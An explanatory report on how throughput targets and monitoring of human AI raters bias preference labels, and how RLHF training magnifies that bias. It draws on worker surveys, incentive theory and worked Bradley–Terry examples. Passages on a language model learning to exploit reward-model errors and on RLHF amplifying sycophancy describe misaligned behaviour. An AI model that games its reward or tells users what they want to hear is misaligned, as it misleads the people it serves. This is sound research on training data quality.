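# Feedback for AI systems from raters who are judged on speed and output

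## Who rates AI output, and how is their own work judged?

Human feedback is the judgements people make about an AI system's outputs, which its developer uses to train the system further or to choose between versions of it. A rater is anyone whose judgement is used in this way. Some raters do this for a living, comparing chatbot answers for a contractor, often from home. Others do it as part of another job, such as a customer-service worker who rewrites a reply drafted by software, or a doctor who corrects a machine-written note. Many in both groups work under throughput metrics, which measure how much a worker processes in a given time and which employers use to pay, rank or discipline staff. The affected person, meaning the customer, patient, claimant or other user who bears the consequences of an output, usually has no part in rating it. If hurried raters favour answers that are quick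 to review, a developer who trains on their judgements may build a system that suits the raters better than the affected person.

A rater with no medical training might have five minutes to compare two answers about the dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Answer A gives a usual starting dose, followed by three paragraphs on when a doctor would prescribe less, such as when the patient has kidney disease. Answer B gives only a dose, in a neat table. Checking A against a reliable reference would take ten minutes. B looks right and is faster to read, so the rater marks it as better.

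The two answers are an illustration, but Google did give its contractors a task like this. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, relaying a 2023 Bloomberg investigation, describes internal training documents in which contractors had to judge lisinopril dosage recommendations from Google's chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini). They had minutes to respond. In some cases they could rely on "current knowledge or quick web search" and did not need to do "a rigorous fact check".

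### From a click to a model's behaviour

The rater's click produces a preference label, a record that the rater ranked one output above another. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest way to train a model with these labels. People rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people have ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a second model that scores any output. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

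A rater's click has wide effects because it helps train a reward model. The developer adjusts the reward model's internal numbers until, in most pairs of outputs, it gives the higher score to the one raters preferred. The preference labels don't include raters' reasons, so the reward model learns to score highly whatever the preferred texts have in common, such as accuracy, brevity, a confident tone or a neat table. It then scores vast numbers of outputs that no rater has seen, about other drugs or about mortgages. If raters chose answers like B because they were more accurate, users get more accurate answers, but if raters chose them because they were quicker to read, the language model will tend to produce answers that are quicker to read, even when a patient needed the paragraph about kidneys.

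One hasty rating has almost no effect. Errors in no consistent direction, called label noise, shrink when many labels are averaged, but errors that many labels share, called label bias, remain. Timing every rater on a project is an obvious possible cause of label bias.

Some training methods do not use a reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the preference labels, and Coyne thinks almost all of the same analysis applies to it. In other methods, a language model does the ranking, which costs far less than human labour, but people still choose the principles it applies.

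Labels can also come from people who never set out to rate anything. Software that drafts replies for customer-service workers can log whether a worker sent, edited or ignored each draft. This log is implicit feedback. The developer can count a sent draft as approval, or can pair a discarded draft with the reply the worker wrote instead and record the worker's reply as preferred. The data are then used in the same way as the click on answer B. Unlike the hired rater, who was told to judge quality, the customer-service worker was trying to finish a conversation.

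### Who measures whom

AI developers often do not employ the people who label their data. Google, OpenAI and others buy the work from vendors such as Telus, Scale AI, Mercor and GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. The vendors may hire through other firms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, mentions at least seven staffing companies that employ people for GlobalLogic alone. Nobody outside the companies knows how many raters there are. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate from a person who has worked with GlobalLogic's raters that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the magazine.

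Time pressure can start above the rater's own manager. A worker at Digitive, one of the firms that supply GlobalLogic, recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of all rating projects for Google warned staff that they would lose their jobs unless they worked faster, because the firm had not yet secured the project. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with how the business works. Vendors compete for the developer's contract and can offer more labels per hour to win it. The vendor then judges raters by their speed and by how often their answers match the expected ones.

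People affected by AI output have little chance to judge the raters' work. Chatbot users can press a thumbs-down button, but a patient who took the wrong dose may never connect the harm with an AI's answer. None of the workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity study describes a report of harm reaching the person who rated the answer, or changing that person's pay. In a call centre, the employer judges the worker instead of a vendor, usually by average handle time, the mean time a support agent spends on one customer contact, though customers may also fill in a survey.

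### What a rater speaks for

Whether choosing B counts as a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that developers seldom say this explicitly, and he distinguishes three roles a rater might play.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the system's designers and answer as the designers would have with enough time. His clearest example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They drafted the instructions, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and tended not to hire applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under this model, the rater's convenient choice is an error if the designers would have picked A after reading both answers properly. The designers can then overrule the rater without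 further argument. They can also look for such errors with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with ordinary ones. But the patient's interest counts only as far as the designers share it, so designers who also like neat tables and skip the part about the kidneys will not notice the error.

Under the evidence model, raters supply information that the designers lack. Sometimes that information concerns a fact, such as medication dosage, which is Coyne's example. The time a rater saves is not evidence about the right dose of lisinopril, so letting convenience influence the rating is simply an error, though it may be hard to see. Coyne accepts agreement between raters as a sensible check on factual questions, since people who converge have probably converged on something real. Shared time pressure weakens that inference. Twenty raters who all lacked the time to look up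 the dose can agree on response B for the same bad reason, and Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual mathematical argument for trusting a majority, requires that voters err independently.

Raters can also be evidence of what a community thinks or likes, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. Rating by convenience is harder to fault here, because users get tired too, and a rater who finds an answer tiresome may be reporting something true about readers in general. But raters and users get tired for different reasons. Someone who has just received a prescription will happily spend ten minutes on three paragraphs about it, but a rater who loses money after the fifth minute will not. Any impatience that comes from the job reflects the rater's working conditions, not how users would react to the answer.

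Under the authority model, raters settle a question because of who they are, as a kind of "mini-legislature" drawn from the public. Their judgments aren't measured against an independent standard, so a preference for short answers would be legitimate. This is the only one of the three models that could excuse the rater's choice. Coyne holds that raters gain such authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to be bound by them. A pool that a vendor recruits by price and availability is neither random nor representative. Even a proper representative has a conflict of interest when voting one way raises her hourly pay, and political institutions treat that as a fault whether or not her vote is accurate.

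For the lisinopril pair, the effect of the rater's hurry is an error under any interpretation that fits the question. Whether it is also an error in ratings of tone or length depends on how closely the rater's situation resembles the user's.

Real projects mix the roles. In a 2022 Anthropic paper that Coyne places mainly under evidence, the researchers did not filter workers by agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but they kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases. Instructions also often leave the role unclear. A rater who is told to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, her own view or her neighbours' view, and Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement between raters. He suggests wording the question to fit the role, such as "Which best fits company policy?"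 for extension or a question that begins with "Given what you know" for evidence of fact. Where the standard stays vague, it seems plausible that raters work to a visible countdown instead, though Coyne does not discuss timers.

He describes a related hazard, in which a developer presents raters as independent experts or as representatives while controlling their judgements, and so appears to be no longer responsible for the result. A time limit is one means of control. An expert who isn't allowed to look anything up gives weaker evidence than the title "expert" suggests.

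### Timers and rates of pay

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity give the fullest account of the targets in US data work. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results on 30 September. The two organisations tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it through social media and worker networks.

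People with a grievance had more reason to answer than contented ones. The union is organising this workforce, and the study ends in a list of demands. Some of its figures are inconsistent. Independent contractors make up 23% of respondents in one passage and 19% in another, and "nearly a quarter" appears next to the figure 31%. The sample also includes content moderators and writers along with raters. For these reasons, the study is weak evidence of how common certain practices are, though it is good evidence that they exist.

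Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet average estimated times (AETs), which are set lengths of time for handling a task. More than half of that group (perhaps 55 people or a few more) felt that the AET was often too short to complete the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them to someone else at least occasionally because they lacked time, and 33% did so frequently every week. The accuracy finding reflects workers' opinions of their own work, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not compare timed labels with untimed ones.

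Workers described in interviews how a time estimate can turn into a pay cut. A Telus worker who reviews YouTube videos for rule violations said that reviewers might get five minutes for a three-hour video, and that one who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Other Telus workers in the study put their pay at about $14 an hour. At that rate, the reviewer who takes ten minutes gets about $1.17, or $7 an hour, and is paid nothing for the second five minutes, when they might find the violation. A former worker for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, described projects with essay-length material and an expected turnaround of five minutes, and others where the task expired at a fixed limit and the whole hour went unpaid. In one project, the worker had two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and was paid nothing if it didn't. This rewards testers for finding the quickest way to make a model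 misbehave, which may not be the most dangerous.

Each of those is one worker's account, as is the one in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, in which a man it calls John says he was paid a reduced rate for time beyond the expected hours. The terms differ, but in all of these accounts extra care costs the worker money.

In the best-known case, the Guardian and WIRED reported in 2025 on GlobalLogic workers who rate Google's AI products. Their timers were cut from 30 minutes a task to 15, and to five on one project. Two Digitive workers on Google projects gave similar accounts to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. One fact-checks all day, with five minutes per task and a handling time that managers "closely monitor". She called herself "a factory worker for knowledge". The other called the AET "the almighty driver", especially after layoffs, and said workers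 cannot see whether their speed is average or better. Because they don't know what speed is safe, they have a reason to work faster than the stated target.

Piece rates have the same effect without a timer. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. At 25 cents, a worker who takes one minute per task earns $15 an hour, and one who takes three minutes earns $5. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of a Kenyan association of data labellers, objected to much lower rates at Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary. Scale AI told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear and offers hourly rates at or above the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. Both statements could be true of different workers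 on the same piece rate, since their hourly earnings depend on how fast they work.

Some data workers don't depend on the money. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* summarises a survey by Ter Hoeven of more than 5,000 people who do data work through platforms. It classed 73% of them as "explorers", who often do the work temporarily or occasionally, some as a pastime. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, respondents worked a median of 29 paid hours a week, and 45% had no other job. The two surveys reached very different people. Occasional workers have less to fear from losing access, and presumably hurry less. But someone who works 29 hours a week produces many more labels than an occasional worker, so the share of workers who need the pay understates how much of the training data comes from them.

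### Accuracy scores and the right to skip

Vendors also check quality, which conflicts with the pressure to work fast. One Telus worker described weekly ratings based on quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using guidance documents that did not cover the range of AI responses they saw. Raters who fail may be suspended. Of the survey's respondents, 31% said a vendor had suspended them at some point, and 88% of those got no pay for the period. This gives raters good reason to be careful, at least on tasks that look like checks.

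The checks reward matching somebody's expected answer. The former Outlier worker, a business specialist, said that a reviewer without that background had marked down one of the worker's responses. Managers did not always want to spend labour on an appeal. They called it "a numbers game" and advised submitting more good work to raise the average. Other workers said that their tasks were rejected without explanation, and only 14% of respondents thought that the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear. Workers who cannot find out why an answer failed can learn to guess what the reviewer will accept, but they cannot get better at judging.

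In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that people rating Gemini through GlobalLogic could no longer skip prompts because they lacked the expertise to judge them. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) gives both versions of the rule. Raters without "critical expertise", for instance in coding or mathematics, had been told to skip the task. They were now told to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge.

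Google's spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters do not review answers for content alone and also give valuable feedback on style and format. She added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and are used in aggregate to measure how well the systems are working. The first point is fair, because a layperson can tell whether an answer about lisinopril is readable, but the note has to stay attached to the rating. Otherwise, a rating of the answer's layout could be mistaken for a rating of its medical content. The second point matters less than it seems to, because if ratings help Google decide which version of a model to release, they affect what users get even when no rating enters a reward model.

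A case from the union's study shows how much a rating can depend on expertise. A response evaluator in Arkansas, working for a GlobalLogic subcontractor, had a task in which the model suggested ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause. The evaluator called this "completely false" and offered it as an example of the harm such models could do. Yet the American Academy of Neurology's 2013 guideline on the condition listed ginkgo extract among the treatments that probably help. The evaluator was conscientious and had reason to worry about people treating themselves, but seems to have got the medical fact wrong. Correcting it would have taken a specialist or a proper search.

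Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, told the media organisation More Perfect Union that managers discouraged such searches. He said raters who did not know something were told to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes" and move on. If the practice was common, Google was receiving Gemini's own answers as human feedback, and raters would have confirmed Gemini's mistakes. Another contractor on Google projects, in Texas, reported rating tasks that were "literally about rating AI tasks". The automatic raters that replace hurried people may therefore also learn their habits.

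### Expert work under monitoring

Since about 2025, a growing share of the work has gone to professionals. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes a long passage from Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine that explains why. Models trained on people's grades of whole answers became very good at sounding smart but remained too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. AI companies therefore set out to create comparable tests for other fields, and have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for a job well done. A grader, often another language model, can check each output against these criteria, and the total score steers training.

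The pay can be far better. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour and beyond. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week and that hourly contracts are its most common kind. In principle, hourly pay removes the penalty for a slow, careful answer, but the vendor then bears the cost of slow work and monitors raters' hours.

Mercor's workers must install Insightful, a time-tracking program. Mercor says the program may take periodic screenshots to confirm that they are working, but does not access files or applications they keep closed while the timer runs. Workers must not leave the timer on while idle or add or edit time themselves, and Mercor reviews logged time for extended idle periods. None of these rules sets a number of tasks per hour. Mercor says it wants billed hours to reflect real project work done by the person it hired.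 A client paying $150 an hour for a lawyer's judgement has an obvious interest in knowing that a lawyer supplied it, and the affected person shares that interest.

How raters are judged depends heavily on what the monitoring software counts as work. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) gives his own account of working for a platform he does not name, where he began matching images and writing descriptive prompts in late 2025. He did not object to time tracking, but he did object to a productivity score that, as he understood it, counted mouse movement as work and dropped if the mouse was still for more than a few seconds. Workers who scored below 65% risked restricted access to tasks. He began moving the mouse around the desk while he read, then stopped accepting tasks that involved reading or video because they would hurt his score however well he did them.

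His account is the only one of its kind here, though Dzieza, who spoke with dozens of workers, also writes of each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics" in a passage that Longreads quotes. Checking Salomons's labels, which may have been excellent, would not reveal the problem he describes, because it affects which tasks get a careful person at all. If others on the platform reacted as he did, the long passages went to people who cared less about their scores or were willing to skim.

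Time to think matters more when raters write grading criteria than when they label preferences, because a criterion applies to every output the developer grades with it, while a preference label is one of thousands. Suppose a doctor writing criteria for questions about lisinopril stops typing for several minutes to work out what a safe answer must contain. Activity-tracking software may log those minutes as idle. If she rushes instead and leaves out kidney function, every answer that omits it can still earn full marks.

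## Why would a speed target change which answer a rater prefers?

When the doctor stops typing to think, she is doing a part of her job that the tracking software cannot record. The standard economic model of such jobs comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which tries to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could measure output and pay for it. The paper begins with the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which no test measured.

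The same reasoning explains why a speed target makes raters less careful, but not why less careful raters would favour one kind of answer. Unless they do, their errors are label noise rather than label bias.

### Speed and care in one job

In the model, a worker divides effort between speed, which the employer measures, and care, which it does not. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured speed. Both kinds of effort are tiring, and the more effort the worker puts into speed, the more tiring extra care becomes. The worker adds each kind of effort until the strain of one more unit would outweigh its benefit. Care earns no money, but Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so the worker still takes some care. If the employer raises the rate for speed, the worker speeds up and takes less care because extra care has become more tiring.

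Take some invented numbers. Let s be effort on speed and q effort on care, and suppose that a worker on a fixed wage would choose 4 units of each. Moving away from that point costs the worker

½(s − 4)² + ½(q − 4)² + ½(s − 4)(q − 4),

where the last term makes the two kinds of effort compete. If the employer pays a rate p for speed and nothing for care, the worker does best at s = 4 + 4p/3 and q = 4 − 2p/3. A rate of 1.5 raises speed to 6 and lowers care to 3. A rate of 3 gives 8 and 2. The worker has not become lazy, since total effort has gone up from 8 to 10, but care has halved.

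An employer that values care should therefore pay less for speed than speed is worth. If the employer can measure speed exactly, the best rate in this example is the value of a unit of speed minus half the value of a unit of care. Once care is worth twice as much as speed, the best rate is zero, no matter how well the employer can measure speed. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) describes two ways to encourage quality. The employer can pay for it directly, even if the measure is poor, or pay less for quantity, so that the worker gives up less pay by putting effort into quality.

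The case for fixed pay is strongest when the worker draws on a single pool of attention for both tasks and finds neither more tiring than the other. Any payment for speed then leads the worker to put all their attention into speed. If the work is worthless without some care, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the employer does best with a fixed wage, even if the worker does not mind risk. A worker on a fixed wage gains nothing by favouring either task, so is willing to divide their attention as the employer asks.

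Another remedy is for the employer to split the work between two workers, giving one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak ones. A vendor could pay some raters by the piece to judge layout and others by the hour to check doses. But within a single comparison, the same rater supplies both speed and care. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a worker on piece rates "might always be able to substitute speed for attention to details".

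The results depend on several assumptions: pay rises linearly with measured performance, the worker knows the terms and chooses only once how to divide their effort, and working faster makes it harder to be careful. If careful work instead made raters faster, for instance because those who had studied the guidelines spent less time looking things up, paying for speed would also encourage care.

"Best" in these results means best for the employer and the worker together. A patient's health counts only to the extent that the employer loses something when the patient is harmed. A vendor that sells labels in bulk to a developer who cannot easily check them has less reason than the employer in the model to want careful work.

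Holmstrom argues that trying to impress a superior or win promotion distorts employees' work in much the same way as a bonus does. A target that raters must meet to keep their jobs can therefore work like paying them for speed.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the prediction in five factories in Fujian, China, which made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers in the study could earn an output bonus worth about 40% of base pay. Ordinary inspections could not trace a defect to the person who made it, so the researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded its maker. Under the bonus, output rose by 25.6% on average and the defect rate rose by 61.3%.

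The loss of quality came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by half and whose defect rate almost doubled. Workers already on piece rates produced only 4.9% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues infer from this that the piece-rate workers were already working near their limit before the bonus. If raters respond similarly, a new speed target would harm quality most among professionals on hourly pay and have less effect on crowdworkers on piece rates, who are already hurrying.

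Other field experiments that Hong and colleagues review found no fall in quality when pay for quantity went up. In most of these earlier studies, workers knew that the employer could observe quality, and they expected to keep working there. Employers can only partly observe the quality of raters' work, because gold questions and reviewers catch some careless labels and miss others.

### From less care to a preference for one answer

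A speed target can bias a rater towards one answer because the rater may read less, have a stake in the output, or guess what a checker expects. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out this bias. It models a rater who, on each comparison, either pays attention and reports a real preference or picks at random, so in that model speed targets would produce only label noise.

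A rater who stops reading early to meet a speed target has to choose by what is visible at a glance, such as a neat table, tidy headings or a confident first line. Other hurried raters see the same features, so they make similar errors. Raters who skim may also choose the longer answer without reading it, because they take length as a sign of thoroughness. More time per task should reduce this reliance on appearance, since raters could read the details and take them into account.

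Support agents and clinicians have another reason to prefer a convenient answer: they have to use the one they choose. A crowdworker who picks the longer of two replies moves on to the next pair, but a support agent who sends it may have to stay on the line while the customer follows the instructions, and those minutes count toward the agent's average handle time. The agent may therefore read both replies carefully, know which would help the customer more, and still send the one that ends the call sooner. Extra reading time would not change that choice. Counting repeat calls against the same agent might, because leaving a problem unsolved could then hurt the agent's performance record.

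Vendors score raters on accuracy as well as speed, and the accuracy scores give raters a reason to guess what the checker will choose. A rater whose standing depends on matching a reviewer or a majority can predict which answer the others will pick instead of judging which is better. If 65% of hurried colleagues choose B, a rater who wants to match them should choose B every time, even when A seems better. Guessing can turn a modest majority into near unanimity, which a vendor might mistake for reliability. Holmstrom describes a similar habit in firms, where a strong wish to impress can lead to "wasteful pandering".

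Formal work on annotation confirms that a check can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), annotators earn a bonus if their results on a sample of tasks pass a statistical test, and they choose their effort with the test in mind. Liu and colleagues calculate how far the company's result falls short of what it would get if it could see quality directly. Checking four times as many labels slightly more than halves this shortfall under a pass-or-fail bonus, and cuts it to a quarter when pay rises steadily with measured quality. The annotators in both papers decide how careful to be but do not guess at a checker's opinion, so the idea that such guessing tilts their ratings is a plausible extension of this work.

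### Adding minutes to the Bradley–Terry model

Developers commonly turn preference labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To include a speed target, divide the gap into what the answers do for the affected person and what they do for the rater's time:

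P(A preferred to B) = σ(welfare gap − weight × minutes saved by B).

The added part is a convenience term. For a support agent, the minutes are time on the call. For a crowdworker, they are the reading and checking time that the worker can save by choosing B.

Suppose a customer's internet connection keeps dropping. Reply A walks the customer through a settings change that fixes the fault. Reply B suggests restarting the router, which helps for an hour, and ends the call 4 minutes sooner. Let the welfare gap be 1 in A's favour, so that support agents under no time pressure choose A 73% of the time. If a handle-time target then gives each minute a weight of 0.4, A's net advantage becomes 1 − (0.4 × 4) = −0.6, and agents choose A in only 35% of comparisons. These numbers are invented, and the weight matters most. With these replies, any weight above 0.25 a minute leads agents to choose B in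 most comparisons, even though it leaves the fault in place.

Label noise has a much milder effect. If 40% of the labels are coin flips and the rest come from unpressured raters, A wins 0.6 × 73% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 64% of comparisons. The coin flips shrink A's lead, so the developer needs roughly three times as many labels to be equally sure of it. But A stays ahead unless every label is a coin flip.

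When labels are biased, collecting more of them makes matters worse. If 101 independent raters each choose A 64% of the time, the majority will almost certainly choose A. If each chooses A 35% of the time, the chance of a majority for A is about one in a thousand. The jury theorem also requires voters to be right more often than wrong, and a strong enough speed target makes raters wrong more often than right, even if they never influence one another.

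Real workforces include both pressured and unpressured raters. If pressured raters supply a share f of the labels, A's overall share is 73% − f × 38%, because unpressured raters choose A 73% of the time and pressure lowers that rate by about 38 percentage points. A's share falls below half once f passes about 61%. A developer could therefore record a majority for B even if a substantial minority of its raters were unpressured and most of them chose A.

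Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, derive the same mixture for a different cause. They suspect that long exposure to stressful or distressing work makes raters favour replies that offer immediate emotional validation. In their notation, p₀ is the probability of a preference in the absence of strain, δ is the change that strain produces, and the labels as a whole show

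p̄ = p₀ + f × δ.

For the router replies, p₀ is 0.73 and δ is −0.38. The equation applies to any condition that shifts raters' preferences in one direction, whether distress or a countdown clock. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose the equation as part of a hypothesis, along with a protocol for auditing labels, but they have not measured f or δ.

They also explain the effect of shared working conditions. Raters at one vendor may resemble one another because they have the same managers, tools and hours. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the developer's estimates less certain but does not change the average tilt, f × δ. The labels will lean towards B even if the raters are independent, as long as many of them face the same time pressure.

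### What training does to a small tilt

The tilt can grow when the developer trains the language model on the reward model's scores. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a language model produces each possible answer, and the reference policy is the model's policy before this training. In KL-regularised training, the developer looks for the policy that maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, weighted by a coefficient. Without it, the language model tends to learn to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

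In the ideal case, the best policy has an exact formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use in their analysis. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/coefficient). For two answers this gives

new odds of A to B = old odds × e^(reward gap/coefficient).

Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and the coefficient is 0.2. If all the raters are pressured, the reward model learns a gap of −0.6. Dividing by 0.2 gives log-odds of −3, or odds of about 0.05 to 1, so the trained model produces A about 5% of the time. If 40% of the ratings are coin flips instead, the learned gap is the logarithm of 64/36, or 0.57, and the trained model produces A about 95% of the time.

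| Source of the labels | Labels favouring A | Learned reward gap | A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpressured raters only | 73% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 40% coin flips, rest unpressured | 64% | 0.57 | 94.5% |
| 50% pressured, rest unpressured | 54% | 0.17 | 70% |
| 70% pressured, rest unpressured | 47% | −0.13 | 34% |
| Pressured raters only | 35% | −0.60 | 5% |

Biased labels do harm well before they reverse the majority preference. When half the labels come from pressured raters, A still wins most comparisons, but the trained model produces B nearly a third of the time. About 82% of the labels would have to be coin flips to do as much damage. Training also magnifies small shifts in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a shift from 50% to 53%, which with a coefficient of 0.2 would move the trained model from 50% to about 65%.

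Shapira and colleagues prove that training can barely shift a behaviour that the reference policy almost always or almost never shows. If the reference policy gave reply A 99% of the time, the same fully biased labels would reduce that to about 83%, a large fall but still far from 5%.

For any one question, the developer's labels may cover many pairs of a thorough and a quick answer. Shapira and colleagues show that, when training pressure is light, whether the language model shifts toward thorough or quick answers depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the thorough one. This average gives a lot of weight to lopsided results. One pair in which raters choose the thorough answer 99% of the time balances about 23 pairs in which they choose it 45% of the time. A plainly terrible quick answer therefore gives the model some protection against shifting toward quick answers, but one that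 looks adequate gives none.

All these figures are for an ideal case with unlimited labels, a reward model that fits them perfectly and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues tested the last step of the argument on real reward models, though the bias they studied was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question, they collected 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement with the user became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This is good evidence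 that a bias in the reward changes behaviour in the expected direction, but it doesn't show whether hurried raters create such a bias.

### What the labels leave out

The reward model receives the question and the answers, but not the time limit, the rate of pay or the length of the queue. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the rater's choice but is not in the reward model's training data. They list several sources, including differences between raters, irrational choices and facts that only the rater can see. They do not discuss timers, but a timer fits the definition.

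They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. In their version, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to each of the other answers. With only two answers, this is the same as majority rule, which is why the ranking of the router replies reverses at 61%. With more answers, the ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to a poor answer C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. B then scores 70% and A scores 57.5%, although most raters who compared the two chose A.

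Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds random variation that is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, with no unusual gaps. Ordinary inattention might come close to meeting these conditions, but time saved does not, because it depends on the answer. Every pressured support agent saves the same 4 minutes by choosing B.

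Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for some combinations of preferences and hidden context, even unlimited comparisons cannot be enough to determine which answer is better on average. In the router example, a 35% share for A could come from a welfare gap of 1 and a convenience term of 1.6. It could also come from a welfare gap of −0.6 and no convenience term, which would mean that B was the better reply. The reward model would learn the same score in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer needs other information, such as labels on the same pair from people under different time limits.

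One proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to give each answer a range of scores. A wide range suggests that something outside the data is affecting the raters. In a test on comparisons that Anthropic had collected partly for helpfulness and partly for harmlessness, one version of the method found that the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. Mixing hurried and unhurried raters might lower the percentage in the same way. If all the raters hurried equally, it might not fall, because they would agree with each other.

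Hidden context can also conceal how much an answer matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on university admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little reading but may mean that a poorer pupil misses the chance to study. The lisinopril answers have the same problem. Most patients lose little if the answer omits kidney disease, but a few could lose a great deal. A comparison records only which answer somebody preferred, so giving raters more time would not solve this by itself.

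### When the quick answer is the better one

The convenience term does harm only when the answer that saves the rater time is worse for the affected person, which is often not the case. Customers also dislike long calls, so if both router replies fixed the fault, the one that took 4 minutes less would be better for everyone. The welfare gap should already include the value of the customer's time. Holmstrom's lecture makes the general point that a performance measure causes less trouble the more closely it matches what the employer values.

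With a convenience term of 1.6, the speed target reverses the majority only when A's welfare advantage is between 0 and 1.6. If B is better for the customer, the target pushes raters towards the better reply. If A is better by more than 1.6, most raters choose it anyway. The answers that lose their majority are therefore somewhat better and somewhat slower, such as a reply with one more diagnostic question or a dose with a warning attached. Some reversals may also involve serious harm, because the model uses the advantage raters can see, and a rare danger may look minor to them.

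B saves 4 minutes on the first call, but if it leaves the fault in place, the customer may have to call again and would then spend more time in total than A would have taken. If a different support agent answers the second call, the first agent's average handle time is still lower because they chose B.

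## How do pay, deadlines and checks change crowdworkers' answers?

Researchers can test parts of this reasoning on online labour platforms, where they can hire hundreds of people for one task and randomly assign their pay or deadlines. Most of the experiments on pay took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where requesters post small tasks at a fixed price and can reject work they consider poor. A worker whose work is rejected isn't paid for it and gets a lower approval rating, which can shut them out of later tasks. In nearly all the experiments, the researchers knew the right answers in advance, so they could easily count errors. For the same reason, the results are better evidence about careful work in general than about choosing between two chatbot answers.

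### Pay per task, per minute and per mark

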